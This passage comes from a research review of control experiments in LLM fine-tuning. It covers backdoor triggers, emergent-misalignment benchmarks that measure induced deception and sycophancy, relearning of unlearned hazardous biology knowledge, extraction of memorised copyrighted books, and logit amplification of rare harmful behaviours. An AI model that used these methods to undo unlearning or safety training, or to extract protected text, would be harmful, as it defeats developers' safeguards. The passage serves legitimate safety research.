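General text works best as a control when the target data are also mostly general text. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied models with eight backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger phrase. For example, the words "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made a model continue its text in French. The researchers trained models to ignore one trigger at a time, using web text in which 1% of the samples contained that trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trigger also disabled the French one.

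Bouger and colleagues trained a control model on the same kind of web text but without any triggers, and its backdoors kept working. This rules out the possibility that any further training on web text would have made the model forget its backdoors. Few other explanations remain, because the two datasets differed in only one sample in a hundred.

Shuffling the answers in the training data tests whether a model has learned a rule or only a range of plausible answers. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a control for small models trained on additions of single-digit numbers. The correct answer is the sum plus 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and the sum plus 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 becomes 26 and 3 + 5 becomes 17. The control uses the same answers but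 assigns them to the additions at random.

Both models train on 57 of the 81 possible additions and are tested on the other 24. The control has no rule to learn, so its score on new additions shows how often guessing or memorisation gives the right answer. The manual reports no results. The small test set also limits what a control can show, since even a score of zero out of 24 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

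Shuffled data can have its own effect on the weights, because a model can learn it only by rote. Altaf's most concentrated update came from Wikipedia text with the words in random order. Synthetic text gives the designer more choice over what to keep from the original data. Researchers studying how models recall memorised books use it as a control, along with public-domain works.

### What to hold equal

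Some settings are easy to match because they are in the training code. Marques and colleagues use the same number of repetitions and epochs, learning rate, batch size and limit on gradient size for all their runs, and reset the random seed before each one. Adapter rank and the learning-rate schedule should match too.

Other quantities, such as the number of training steps, depend on the data, so they can differ even when the settings are identical. Domingues and colleagues make one pass through each dataset with about 16,384 tokens per step. At that rate, 6,000 examples averaging 200 tokens take about 73 steps. If the control's answers are longer and its examples average 400 tokens, it takes about 146 steps. Safe answers can be much longer than harmful ones, as they were in Rao and colleagues' financial data. Choosing control answers of similar length keeps the token and step counts close.

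The loss should also cover a similar number of tokens in both runs. Researchers usually mask the prompt in chat data, so the model learns only to produce the answer. General text has no prompt, so the loss normally covers all of it. If answers make up a third of the chat tokens, a general-text run with the same total number of tokens has three times as many to learn from. The chat template should match too, unless the control is meant to test its effect.

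The result of a single run can be misleading because it depends partly on the random seed. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, compliance after Alpaca training differed by up to 25 percentage points between seeds, which could hide many effects of the data or be mistaken for them. Using the same seed for the target and the control gives both adapters the same initial values. Repeating the pair with several seeds shows how much the difference between target and control varies.

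After training, researchers should measure each model's update norm, its KL divergence from the starting model, and how well it learned its own data, because a control that barely changes the model is a poor test of what fine-tuning does by itself.

A control fine-tune on harmless data that leaves a model unchanged provides little evidence if harmful data do not change the model either. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001 after training on thirteen harmful datasets. One of those datasets trained models to give made-up facts. On 23 questions about subjects absent from that dataset, Qwen3.8-27B showed no increase in made-up answers, while Llama-3.3-70B had a shift of 0.974. The Qwen adapters had trained normally, but they reached attention in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, which may have limited their effect.

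### Equal steps, unequal updates

Two runs with the same number of steps can move the weights very different distances. By Luo and colleagues' reasoning, a weight pushed 100 times in the same direction moves about ten times as far as one pushed 100 times in random directions. Training on six thousand pieces of bad medical advice probably pushes the weights more consistently than training on six thousand passages on unrelated subjects.

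A comparison of the two models then mixes the content of the data with the size of the update. As with the GSM8K and Alpaca updates, one can test whether size alone explains the difference by rescaling the control's update to the norm of the target's:

θ_rescaled = θ_start + (‖τ_target‖ / ‖τ_control‖) · τ_control

If the control's update has norm 0.5 and the target's has norm 1.5, this triples the control's update.

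Rescaling an update is not equivalent to training for longer. Rescaling keeps the update's direction fixed, but a longer run might have changed direction because gradients change as the weights move. Tripling an update also raises the KL divergence from the original model about ninefold, as long as the quadratic approximation holds, and may damage the model in ways that no training run would have. Even after rescaling, the two updates can differ in how they are spread across the layers and in how much they change the outputs.

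Shrinking the target's update to the control's norm is therefore also useful. It avoids damage from overshooting, but a behaviour that appears only above a certain update size may disappear, even though the update's direction is unchanged. If both updates are tested at several norms and the target's causes more harm at each, the content of the training data is a better explanation than the size of the update. Random updates of equal norm are a further control, but they test the effect of size without any training.

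One could match the two models on KL instead of norm, preferably measuring KL on ordinary prompts. Harmful answers are themselves a change in output, so matching KL on harmful prompts would remove part of the effect under study.

### An invented example with two controls

Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 2% of test questions (all numbers here are invented). Training it on the target data, which are harmful answers in chat format, raises the rate to 20%. Training the original assistant on general text instead raises the rate to 12%, and training it on harmless answers to the same chat prompts raises the rate to 3%.

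The estimated effect of the target data is 20 − 12 = 8 points against general text and 20 − 3 = 17 points against the matched chat data, and both calculations are correct. Harmful content isn't necessary for a large rise, since training on general text also produced one. Training on the same prompts in chat format didn't produce a large rise in the matched run, so the harmful answers must account for the increase from 3% to 20%.

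Fine-tuning on general text may cause harm by weakening the model's chat habits, which the target data may leave intact because they are in chat format. If the two datasets cause harm in different ways, subtracting one result from the other would not isolate the effect of the harmful content. We therefore can't conclude from the general-text run that 10 of the target's 18 points come from fine-tuning itself.

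The 10 points are also misleading as a share of the rise, because that share depends on the scale. In percentage points, general text reproduces 10 of the 18 points, or 56%. In log-odds, which are closer to the logits that training changes, the figures 2%, 12% and 20% become −3.9, −2.0 and −1.4, and general text reproduces about three quarters of the rise.

The 17-point effect also doesn't show how the harmful answers caused it. They could teach the model a harmful character or be unusually effective at undoing its post-training. A control can identify which part of the data caused a change, but identifying the mechanism requires other evidence.

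With 500 answers from each model, the 8-point difference has a sampling margin of error of about 4.5 points. That margin doesn't account for variation between training seeds, which could change the result further.

### Harmful data against 104 controls

Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark for measuring emergent misalignment, with far more controls than the original experiment on insecure code. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen harmful datasets and trained a control for each of the 104 fine-tunes. In 96 of the pairs, the control's training data had the same prompts as the harmful data but good answers. The tests drew on 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour and left out questions from the same field as the training data.

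| Behaviour | Shift after harmful data | Shift after control data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human views | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| Average over fine-tunes | 0.233 | −0.023 |

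This is strong evidence that the answers in the training data matter, because the prompts, format and settings were the same in nearly all pairs, yet only the harmful answers made the models much worse on average.

The controls also help rule out a loss of ability as the cause. A model that has lost factual knowledge will give more false answers without having become less honest. But the harmful fine-tunes lost only 1.4 points on ability tests and the controls gained 0.1, a difference too small to explain the gap in behaviour.

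A control fine-tune can itself change the behaviour being measured. Harmful data raised the models' deception scores by 0.429 from the starting point, while training on good answers lowered them, so the difference between the two shifts is 0.543. Reporting only that difference would overstate the increase in deception by about a quarter.

This is also why the average near zero does not show that fine-tuning by itself is harmless. Fine-tuning might reduce a model's alignment whatever the data, while good answers restore it, and the two effects could cancel. EMERGE does show that training on good answers has very different results from training on bad ones. Cao and colleagues' Llama became far more compliant after training on Alpaca, which is also harmless. This does not contradict EMERGE, because the training settings and tests were different.

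The one clear exception among the controls was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, which had a shift of 0.275, higher than the overall average for harmful data. No other control exceeded 0.090. Harmful data also changed Ministral more than any other model, with an average shift of 0.565. But Ministral's twelve other controls stayed below 0.090, which suggests that the cause is specific to the code data or to that run, rather than that any training damages the model.

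Secure code has the same subject and format as insecure code, but it was the only control that did not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. Domingues and colleagues accept that training on code in general may explain part of what insecure code did to Ministral. Chance is another possible explanation, because they trained each model on each dataset only once. They also give contradictory accounts of whether a control shares its seed with the harmful run. This matters for a single surprising result, though little for an average over 104 pairs. Repeating the secure-code run with other seeds would test the role of chance, and training on secure answers to the insecure-code prompts would test how much training on code in general contributes.

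### Testing both models on both kinds of text

A control can fail to produce an effect because its data taught the model nothing. Researchers can check for this by testing both the control and the model it is compared with on both kinds of data. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) did this in *Small edits, large models*, a study of whether volunteers can influence language models by adding animal-welfare material to Wikipedia.

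One copy of Llama-3.2-1B was trained on 118 passages written by volunteers, and another on 118 random passages of Wikipedia. The table gives each model's perplexity, where lower is better.

| Test text | Before training | Trained on animal welfare | Trained on random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-welfare passages | 11.9 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Random passages | 15.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 |

Without a control, the fall from 11.9 to 8.4 could mean the model had become better at Wikipedia prose in general. The control makes that unlikely, since training on random passages did not help with the animal-welfare text. The control training did work, lowering perplexity on random passages by 26% (second row). Training on each dataset improved prediction of its own kind of text and slightly worsened prediction of the other.

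The control passages differ from the volunteers' text in both subject and wording, so the design doesn't show whether the first model learned from the subject, the wording or both. Brazilek and colleagues suggest using animal-welfare text by other writers to separate the two.

A larger concern is that the models may have memorised the test passages, which would produce the same pattern in the table. The abstract describes the animal-welfare test text as held out, but the methods section describes training on all 118 passages of each kind and then testing on both sets. The control cannot rule out memorisation, because it would have memorised its own passages too. The study also measured only how well the models predict text, so it does not show that their answers to questions about animals changed.

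### Controls that other people trained

Existing models can serve as controls when new training is too expensive, but they match the target less closely. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen base models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data, Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. The average loss of their smallest Qwen3 model fell from 0.73 to 0.53 (lower is better).

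Oh and Gobet tested whether other kinds of fine-tuning would bring the same benefit, using Nemotron and Hermes models, which other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning and for following instructions. They compared each fine-tuned model with its own base model because the starting models varied. None of the Nemotron or Hermes models improved on its base. Oh and Gobet also tested two models that other researchers had trained on data about human behaviour. Be.FM improved modestly, while Socrates did worse than its base on several tasks.

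These comparisons show that extensive fine-tuning does not usually make a model good at this task by accident, but they do not isolate the effect of the psychology data, because the training procedures also differed. Socrates, for instance, had all its weights trained, whereas Oh and Gobet used LoRA. The format of Psych-101 could also account for some of the gain, since a model scores better simply by learning how the dataset records a choice. A closer control would keep the format and the LoRA settings but assign the recorded choices to the wrong trials.

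Another of their tests suggests that most of the gain did not come from learning the format. They tested the trained models on prompts with the same layout, but with generic phrases in place of the details of what participants saw and what feedback they received. Average performance fell to slightly below chance. If the models had learned only the format, they should have kept most of their advantage. The odd wording of the altered prompts may have caused some of the fall, but the models evidently relied on the content.

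### When general text causes the effect itself

The main weakness of general text as a control for an assistant is that it resembles pre-training data. It has no user, no request and no chat template. Post-training made Altaf's small Qwen model much worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Training that assistant on Wikipedia would improve these predictions again, and so move at least some of them towards the base model's. If the assistant also became less likely to refuse in chat, the control itself would have caused reversion.

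A harmful change after fine-tuning on general text could therefore be a side effect of any fine-tuning or a result of this particular kind of text. If no harmful change appears, and the norm and the KL show that training altered the model, then neither the procedure nor a return to plain text was enough to cause the effect. This ambiguity hardly arises when the starting model is a base model, because it has no post-training to lose. This is one reason general text was a good control for the backdoors and the Wikipedia edits.

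For an assistant, researchers can turn the general text into chat data by making each passage the answer to a request for that passage. In the invented example, if the share of harmful answers then fell from 12% to about 3%, the missing chat format would explain most of the rise. If it stayed near 12%, the cause would be the text itself or something common to both runs.

Training the control on the assistant's own answers avoids both the foreign style and the missing format. But data that match a model's own output barely change the model, so this control can't test the effects of a large update.

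A more complete design would train four models on the same prompts, with either harmful or harmless answers and either with or without the chat template. If training on harmless answers made the model harmful only without the template, the loss of chat format would be responsible. Measuring each model's KL divergence from the base model, on chat prompts and on plain text, would then show whether its outputs had moved back towards the base model's.

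## Why does fine-tuning on unrelated text bring back memorised or unlearned material?

Fine-tuning an assistant on general text can undo part of its post-training, and can also bring back specific knowledge that the text does not contain. Researchers have seen assistants recite passages from novels that they would not normally recite, and recall facts that developers had tried to remove. In both cases, the main question is whether the fine-tuning text was as unrelated to the recovered material as it looked.

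### Recall of books that were not in the fine-tuning data

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They then tested whether the models reproduced 81 copyrighted books word for word, always using books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

The study's main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that fall inside exact matches of at least five consecutive words, with matches pooled over many outputs. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7%, and its longest exact match was 26 words.

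After training on an author's other books, the models' average coverage of that author's held-out books was 35%. They might have hit on more of the right phrases by learning the author's style, so Liu and colleagues trained the models only on Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. Coverage averaged 49%, which shows that such coverage doesn't require learning the tested author's style. The higher average doesn't show that training on Murakami's novels works better than training on an author's own, because the two experiments tested different books. The second set included bestsellers such as *Twilight*, and the models recalled popular books better (a rank correlation of 0.70).

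Murakami might still have been a special case, so the researchers also tried five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. Coverage was nearly the same as after training on Murakami, with a correlation of 0.98.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, brought back about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami's did, so the training text need not be modern or under copyright. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories in the same task format raised coverage of Atwood's novel only slightly and produced almost no long matches. This suggests that fine-tuning on the task is not enough by itself to bring back memorised text.

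Some coverage arises by chance, because any two novels share common phrases. When Liu and colleagues compared books with outputs written for unrelated books, coverage averaged 11%. That baseline may be too low, since a passage that retells the right plot will share more short phrases with the book than a passage about something else. Matches of only five to nine words accounted for about 90% of the covered words in the same-author experiment and 77% in the Murakami experiment.

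The long matches are better evidence. GPT-4o reproduced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*, which cannot be chance. The plot summaries did not supply the text either. Their overlap with the original passages had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match, and many long matches came from a different part of the book than the one summarised.

### Where the text had been

Liu and colleagues also tested the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-405B, both of which Meta has released. The base model's coverage reached 92%, with matches of up to 2,680 words. The assistant's coverage was 10.5% to 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although the fine-tuning text was in English.

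This is good evidence that the model's behaviour reverted, because the base model recited the books and the fine-tuning data did not contain them. Post-training had mostly hidden the memorised text rather than erased it. The result fits the elasticity account but does not show that the weights moved back towards the base model's.

A model can regain one pre-training behaviour without going back to completing raw text. The models that recited novels were still following an instruction to write a passage from a summary. An earlier experiment returned models more fully to base-model behaviour. Liu and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned commercial assistants until they went back to completing raw text, and recovered memorised snippets of at least 50 tokens.

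### Does overlap with pre-training explain the difference?

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings back memorised material when the fine-tuning text overlaps with the pre-training data. They argue that training on familiar text restores a model's access to what it has stored. The models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in pre-training, but not the machine-written stories.

Liu and colleagues cite *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) as support. They say that replay, which means mixing some pre-training data into a later fine-tune, revived knowledge from pre-training even when the fine-tuning task was unrelated. This makes it plausible that familiar text can have this effect, but it doesn't rule out that unfamiliar text can too.

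The comparison between Woolf and the machine-written stories cannot show whether familiarity is the cause, because the texts also differ in style. Liu and colleagues matched the length of the examples, at 300 to 500 words, and used as many stories as Murakami excerpts. But Woolf's prose is difficult and unusual, whereas the stories came from SimpleStories, a collection that a GPT model wrote in plain language. An assistant already writes much like that, so fine-tuning on the stories may have failed to bring back memorised text because it changed the weights too little or left the model's usual style in place.

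The possible explanations make different predictions about which texts should unlock recall:

| Fine-tuning text | If any large update is enough | If overlap with pre-training matters | If human literary style matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolf's novels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine-written stories, with a larger update | Yes | No | No |
| New novels that the model has never seen | Yes | No | Yes |
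| Familiar encyclopedia articles | Yes | Yes | No |

The new novels would be the most useful addition, since they would separate the effect of familiarity from that of literary style. An open model with public pre-training data would be best for this test, because researchers could check that the data didn't include the novels. They could also measure and rescale each weight update, which they cannot do with GPT-4o or Gemini.

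Another weakness is that the test used only one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*. It is one of the better-memorised books in the study, with coverage of 51% to 72% after training on Murakami, and a book that the models had memorised less well might give different results. However, all three models showed the same contrast, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### Recovery after unlearning

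Unlearning is training intended to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material, called the forget set. Most methods also use a retain set, a sample of other text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. If unlearning removed the model's knowledge of the forget set, fine-tuning on harmless text should not bring it back.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested this on the chat model Zephyr-7B with three unlearning methods: RMU, ELM and their own K-FADE. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Zephyr answered 64.3% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and between 29.8% and 30.4% afterwards, while its general knowledge score fell by less than two points.

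They then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps on three kinds of text:

- Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, returned the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. The K-FADE model resisted better.
- Harmless biology papers restored most of the lost performance, even in the K-FADE model.
- A small part of the forget set also restored most of it.

Recovery after training on Wikitext is the strongest evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights, because 200 steps on general encyclopedia articles could hardly teach a model to answer another third of the questions. Recovery after training on the forget set is weaker evidence, since the model may have learned the material again. Training on related papers could also teach the model some of the answers.

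*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) reduced this problem by splitting the WMDP material in two. After unlearning with RMU, training on one half raised accuracy on the other half to between 45% and 51%. Training on documents raised it slightly more than training on questions, so practice with the question format was not the main reason for the recovery. These figures are each run's best score at any point in training, so they slightly overstate the typical recovery.

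WMDP scores are also an imperfect measure of whether a model has forgotten a particular set of documents. *SHRED* (2026) reports that many of the questions depend on knowledge that isn't in those documents. Only 46% of the correct cybersecurity answers shared any keyword with them, and many of those matches were accidental. A model can therefore regain points on WMDP without recovering anything from the documents.

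### Wikitext is not a neutral control

Wikitext had also served as the retain set, so it was not unrelated to the unlearning. K-FADE uses the curvature of the model's outputs on the retain set to choose which weights to change. Its step is proportional to

G⁻¹g

where g is the gradient that makes the forget set less probable and G is the curvature on the retain set. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1 on Wikitext, and the forget set pushes both equally, so that g is (1, 1). A plain gradient step changes the weights by (1, 1). K-FADE changes them by (0.01, 1), which nearly spares the weight that matters most for Wikitext.

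This may explain why K-FADE's unlearning better withstood fine-tuning on Wikitext. If the original weights suited Wikitext well, training on it pushes each weight back in proportion to its curvature times its displacement. The pushes are 100 and 1 after the plain step, and 1 and 1 after K-FADE's step. K-FADE had barely worsened the model's predictions on Wikitext, so training on it had little to correct.

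McKinney and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, though they do not test it directly. K-FADE changed the model's outputs on ordinary instructions the least, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.029, compared with 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM. Fine-tuning on biology papers could still undo K-FADE's unlearning because the retain set for the biology steps contained only Wikitext, so the method was not constrained to preserve the model's predictions on those papers.

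A rising score can also mean that fine-tuning has restored some of the general ability that unlearning damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports this in a Zephyr model unlearned with gradient ascent, a simple method that trains a model to give the forget set a lower probability. Further fine-tuning raised the model's score on the removed material by 17 points, but its general accuracy rose even more, from 26% to 55%. After RMU, by contrast, accuracy on the removed material rose 28 points from near chance. Relearning experiments therefore need to test general ability before and after fine-tuning.

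### Does topic or wording bring knowledge back?

Harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge, perhaps because it covers a related topic. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. On a later benchmark, BLUR, which used closely related, loosely related and unrelated texts, training on more closely related text restored more of the removed material.

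In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that syntactic similarity, meaning similar wording and sentence structure, matters more than topic. They first noticed that BLUR's comparison was unfair because its texts differed in size, so a single pass through each one gave the models different numbers of training steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin-like filler text, restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

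The main experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers took a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned all the answers and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then fine-tuned it on one of two relearning sets and tested whether it could recover the ten names. One set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The other asked for the names of different authors, in wording close to the test's.

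To measure similarity, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

For example, "born in Rome" and "born in Oslo" are both 12 characters long and differ by four edits, so their similarity is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. The name questions about other authors had a similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, while the other questions about the same authors had a similarity of 0.23.

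| Relearning steps | Names recovered after same-author questions | Names recovered after similarly worded questions |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

As a control, Yoon and colleagues used both relearning sets to fine-tune a model that had never learned about the ten authors, and it produced none of the names. The similarly worded questions therefore brought back knowledge that was still in the unlearned model, rather than adding new knowledge.

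The comparison may understate the effect of topic. The same-author questions usually state a name and ask for a fact, such as where the author was born, while the test gives facts and asks for the name. Language models that learn a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in the other. A better set would give other facts about the same authors and ask for their names, in different words from the test. The test also covered only about ten names.

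### What the gradients show

Yoon and colleagues compared the average gradient from each relearning set with the gradient from the removed answers. The cosine similarity was much higher for the similarly worded questions than for the same-author questions under all three unlearning methods they tried. Training on the similarly worded questions therefore moves the weights in a direction closer to that of retraining on the removed answers.

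Part of this alignment is expected because the gradient averages over every token in an answer, and most answers to name questions share a phrase such as "The author's full name is". A high cosine similarity could therefore reflect those shared words rather than the names.

But the shared words are important. During unlearning, the loss rose more on the standard phrases than on the names. When Yoon and colleagues gave the unlearned model the answer up to the name, it completed the answer correctly about 90% of the time. The model had mostly learned not to begin the sentence. Fine-tuning on similarly worded questions taught it to begin such sentences again, and it then produced the name as well.

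To test this explanation, the researchers paraphrased the questions in the forget set so that they no longer followed a single pattern. This lowered their similarity to the relearning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, training on the name questions recovered nothing, and supplying the opening of the answer no longer helped either. This is stronger evidence than the cosine, because the recovery disappeared when the researchers changed the wording.

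Refusal training was easier to undo than unlearning. Models trained to refuse the questions or answer "I don't know" recovered nearly all the names within a few steps. As with Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama, training had changed the models' answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

### How far does the wording explanation extend?

TOFU suits the wording explanation unusually well, because the model had learned invented facts from questions with a rigid pattern. Yoon and colleagues therefore tested knowledge the model had learned in pre-training. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn Harry Potter trivia, then trained it on similar trivia about other fictional worlds, and its knowledge of Harry Potter recovered strongly. Training on paragraphs about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the paragraphs contained answers to five of the ten test questions.

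The trivia also matched the test's question-and-answer format, so it may have taught the model to answer questions again. A further experiment tested this with two relearning texts for a removed biology passage. The first copied the passage's wording but replaced the key facts with unrelated words, and the second copied the form of the test questions. The first text restored far more of the model's test score, almost reaching the original after 24 steps. However, it still named the enzyme that the passage was about, while the second text did not, so topic could explain some of the difference. The test also had only five questions.

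The effect of Lorem Ipsum is harder to explain because it shares no topic with Harry Potter trivia and hardly any wording. Yoon and colleagues point out that its similarity score, 0.18, is close to the 0.19 for text about Harry Potter. But almost any two texts could score this low because they share letters and spaces, so the score does not show that they share sentence structure. Lorem Ipsum may have worked because almost any fine-tuning weakens a fragile suppression. It may also have repaired general damage to the model. The test measured how closely the answers matched the original model's, so a damaged model would score badly whatever it remembered.

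### What a general-text result means

When fine-tuning on general text brings back a behaviour, the effect counts as "not specific to the data" only if quite different texts also bring it back. The Lorem Ipsum result comes closest to meeting this condition, but only in the Harry Potter test. Book recall does not meet it so far, because fine-tuning on Woolf or Murakami restored recall but fine-tuning on machine-written stories did not. Wikitext's effect on unlearned models is ambiguous because Wikitext resembles pre-training data and was also part of the unlearning procedure.

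Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score on the unlearned material from 64% to 30%, and fine-tuning on Wikitext raises it to 60% (these numbers are invented). Researchers could repeat the fine-tuning with shuffled Wikitext and with new machine-written text, scaling the updates so that all three models have the same KL divergence from the unlearned model. If the other two texts also raised the score to about 60%, almost any change of that size would be enough to bring the material back. If the score only reached about 32% with those texts, Wikitext would share something with the unlearned material that the other two lack.

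Further controls that change one property at a time are needed to find out what Wikitext shares with the unlearned material. Encyclopedia articles written after the model's pre-training would match Wikitext's style but be unfamiliar to the model. Paraphrases of Wikitext would keep its topics but change its wording. A different retain set would show whether the recovery depends on the unlearning procedure. Each text should also be used to fine-tune a model that never had the knowledge, as in the TOFU experiment. If that model's score rises too, the text is supplying the answers rather than bringing them back.

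## Can editing the weights directly show which cause is at work?

Editing the weights is an intervention that changes one property of an update to test its effect on behaviour. A norm or a cosine only describes the update. Suppose a fine-tuned assistant refuses less than before, and its update has a cosine of −0.1 with the post-training update. The part of the update that points against post-training may have caused the lost refusals, or it may be unrelated. To find out, one can remove that part and see whether the edited model refuses again.

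Interventions give better evidence of a cause than measurements do, but they can also mislead. If adding a direction to the weights restores refusal, that direction is enough to produce refusals, but the model may have lost them for a different reason.

### Four edits and their predictions

Four edits are especially useful for a fine-tuned assistant:

- Scaling multiplies the update by a number c, giving θ_start + cτ.
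- Interpolation moves the original assistant towards its base model, giving (1 − m)θ_assistant + mθ_base.
- Replacement swaps the update for a random one of the same norm.
- Subtraction removes a direction w that researchers have linked to the behaviour, giving θ_tuned − kw.

| Edit | Interference | Reversion | Size | Learned content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Lost behaviour returns as c falls | Answers grow more like the base model's as c rises | Many abilities fail at large c, and c = −1 does about as much harm as c = 1 | New behaviour grows with c and weakens or reverses at c = −1 |
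| Interpolation | No mix need resemble the fine-tuned model | Some mix resembles the fine-tuned model on many tests | No mix need resemble the fine-tuned model | The fine-tuned model does things that no mix does |
| Replacement | Little harm | Little harm | Similar harm | Little harm |
| Subtraction | Helps only if w contains the conflicting part | Helps only if −w points back towards post-training | No better than subtracting noise of the same length | New behaviour fades and other abilities remain |

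Multiplying the update Δ by c = −1 reverses its direction but keeps its norm. For small updates, the KL divergence from the starting model also stays roughly the same, because its quadratic approximation is equal for Δ and −Δ. If the model refuses less at c = 1 and more at c = −1, the size of the update cannot fully explain the change in refusals.

### Amplifying a difference in outputs

Scaling an update up can expose behaviour that is otherwise too rare to notice. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does something similar with a model's outputs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, runs the models from before and after training on the same text and combines their logits:

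amplified logits = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

It samples the next token from the result, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

Amplifying the output difference leaves the weights unchanged, and the result can differ from scaling the weight update. For example, if fine-tuning raises both weights in the toy network w₁ · w₂ · x from 1 to 2, the output rises from x to 4x. Amplifying the output difference with α = 1 gives 4x + (4x − x) = 7x. Doubling the weight update gives 3 · 3 · x = 9x, because the product of the two weight changes grows from 1 to 4.

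Goodfire tested three kinds of rare behaviour:

| Model and behaviour | α | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B trained on 5% bad medical advice: harmful answers to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Model with a backdoor: the hidden phrase without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo-2-1B after 5% of its reinforcement learning: compliance with a request to say something hurtful | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

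In the third case, the fully trained model complied once in 100 attempts without amplification, so the method had correctly predicted a real change. The rates also depend on how well an AI judge recognises harm. For example, one answer counted as "harmful" suggested that a user unhappy with their husband build a friendship with him before leaving.

Goodfire warns that amplified rates overstate how common a behaviour is. Values of α also aren't comparable between models, because the same α produces a larger change when fine-tuning has moved the logits further. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) therefore compares fine-tunes by KL divergence. Across six adapters for the same model and prompt, failure rates that differed by a factor of about ten thousand followed roughly the same curve when plotted against KL.

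They also estimate the true rate from amplified samples. Their method reverses the output change from a safety fine-tune until failures are common, then extrapolates back:

estimated rate = amplified rate × exp(−s × distance)

Here s is how fast the logarithm of the failure rate rises per unit of amplification. The method estimates s from the token probabilities of the sampled failures. In one test, Qwen3-8B had learned to compare secret tokens securely, but under amplification 124 of its 1,024 answers (12%) were insecure. If s were 1.5, a value made up for illustration, extrapolating back 5.5 units to the fine-tuned model would give about 3 failures in 100,000. In 37 of 41 test cases, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement.

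Amplification can show that training made a behaviour more likely even when ordinary sampling finds no examples. It doesn't show whether the cause is reversion or new learning, because both change a model's outputs.

### Moving an assistant towards its base model

Merging an assistant with its base model by interpolation gives examples of what a partly reverted assistant might look like. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* measured how these merges affect calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

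On MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, Gemma-3-12B's calibration error was 0.02 for the base model and 0.53 for the assistant. A model with weights halfway between the two had a calibration error of 0.27 and an accuracy of 44.1%, higher than both the base model's 42.4% and the assistant's 39.8%. Moving an assistant's weights towards the base model's can therefore improve its calibration and accuracy, and a model can lose safety without losing knowledge.

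Different properties also return at very different rates. The table shows how much of the gap between the assistant and the base model closed after the first tenth of the way back.

| Property | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score on ToxiGen | 65% | 110% |
| Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | 20% | 45% |
| Instruction following on IFEval | 2% | 35% |

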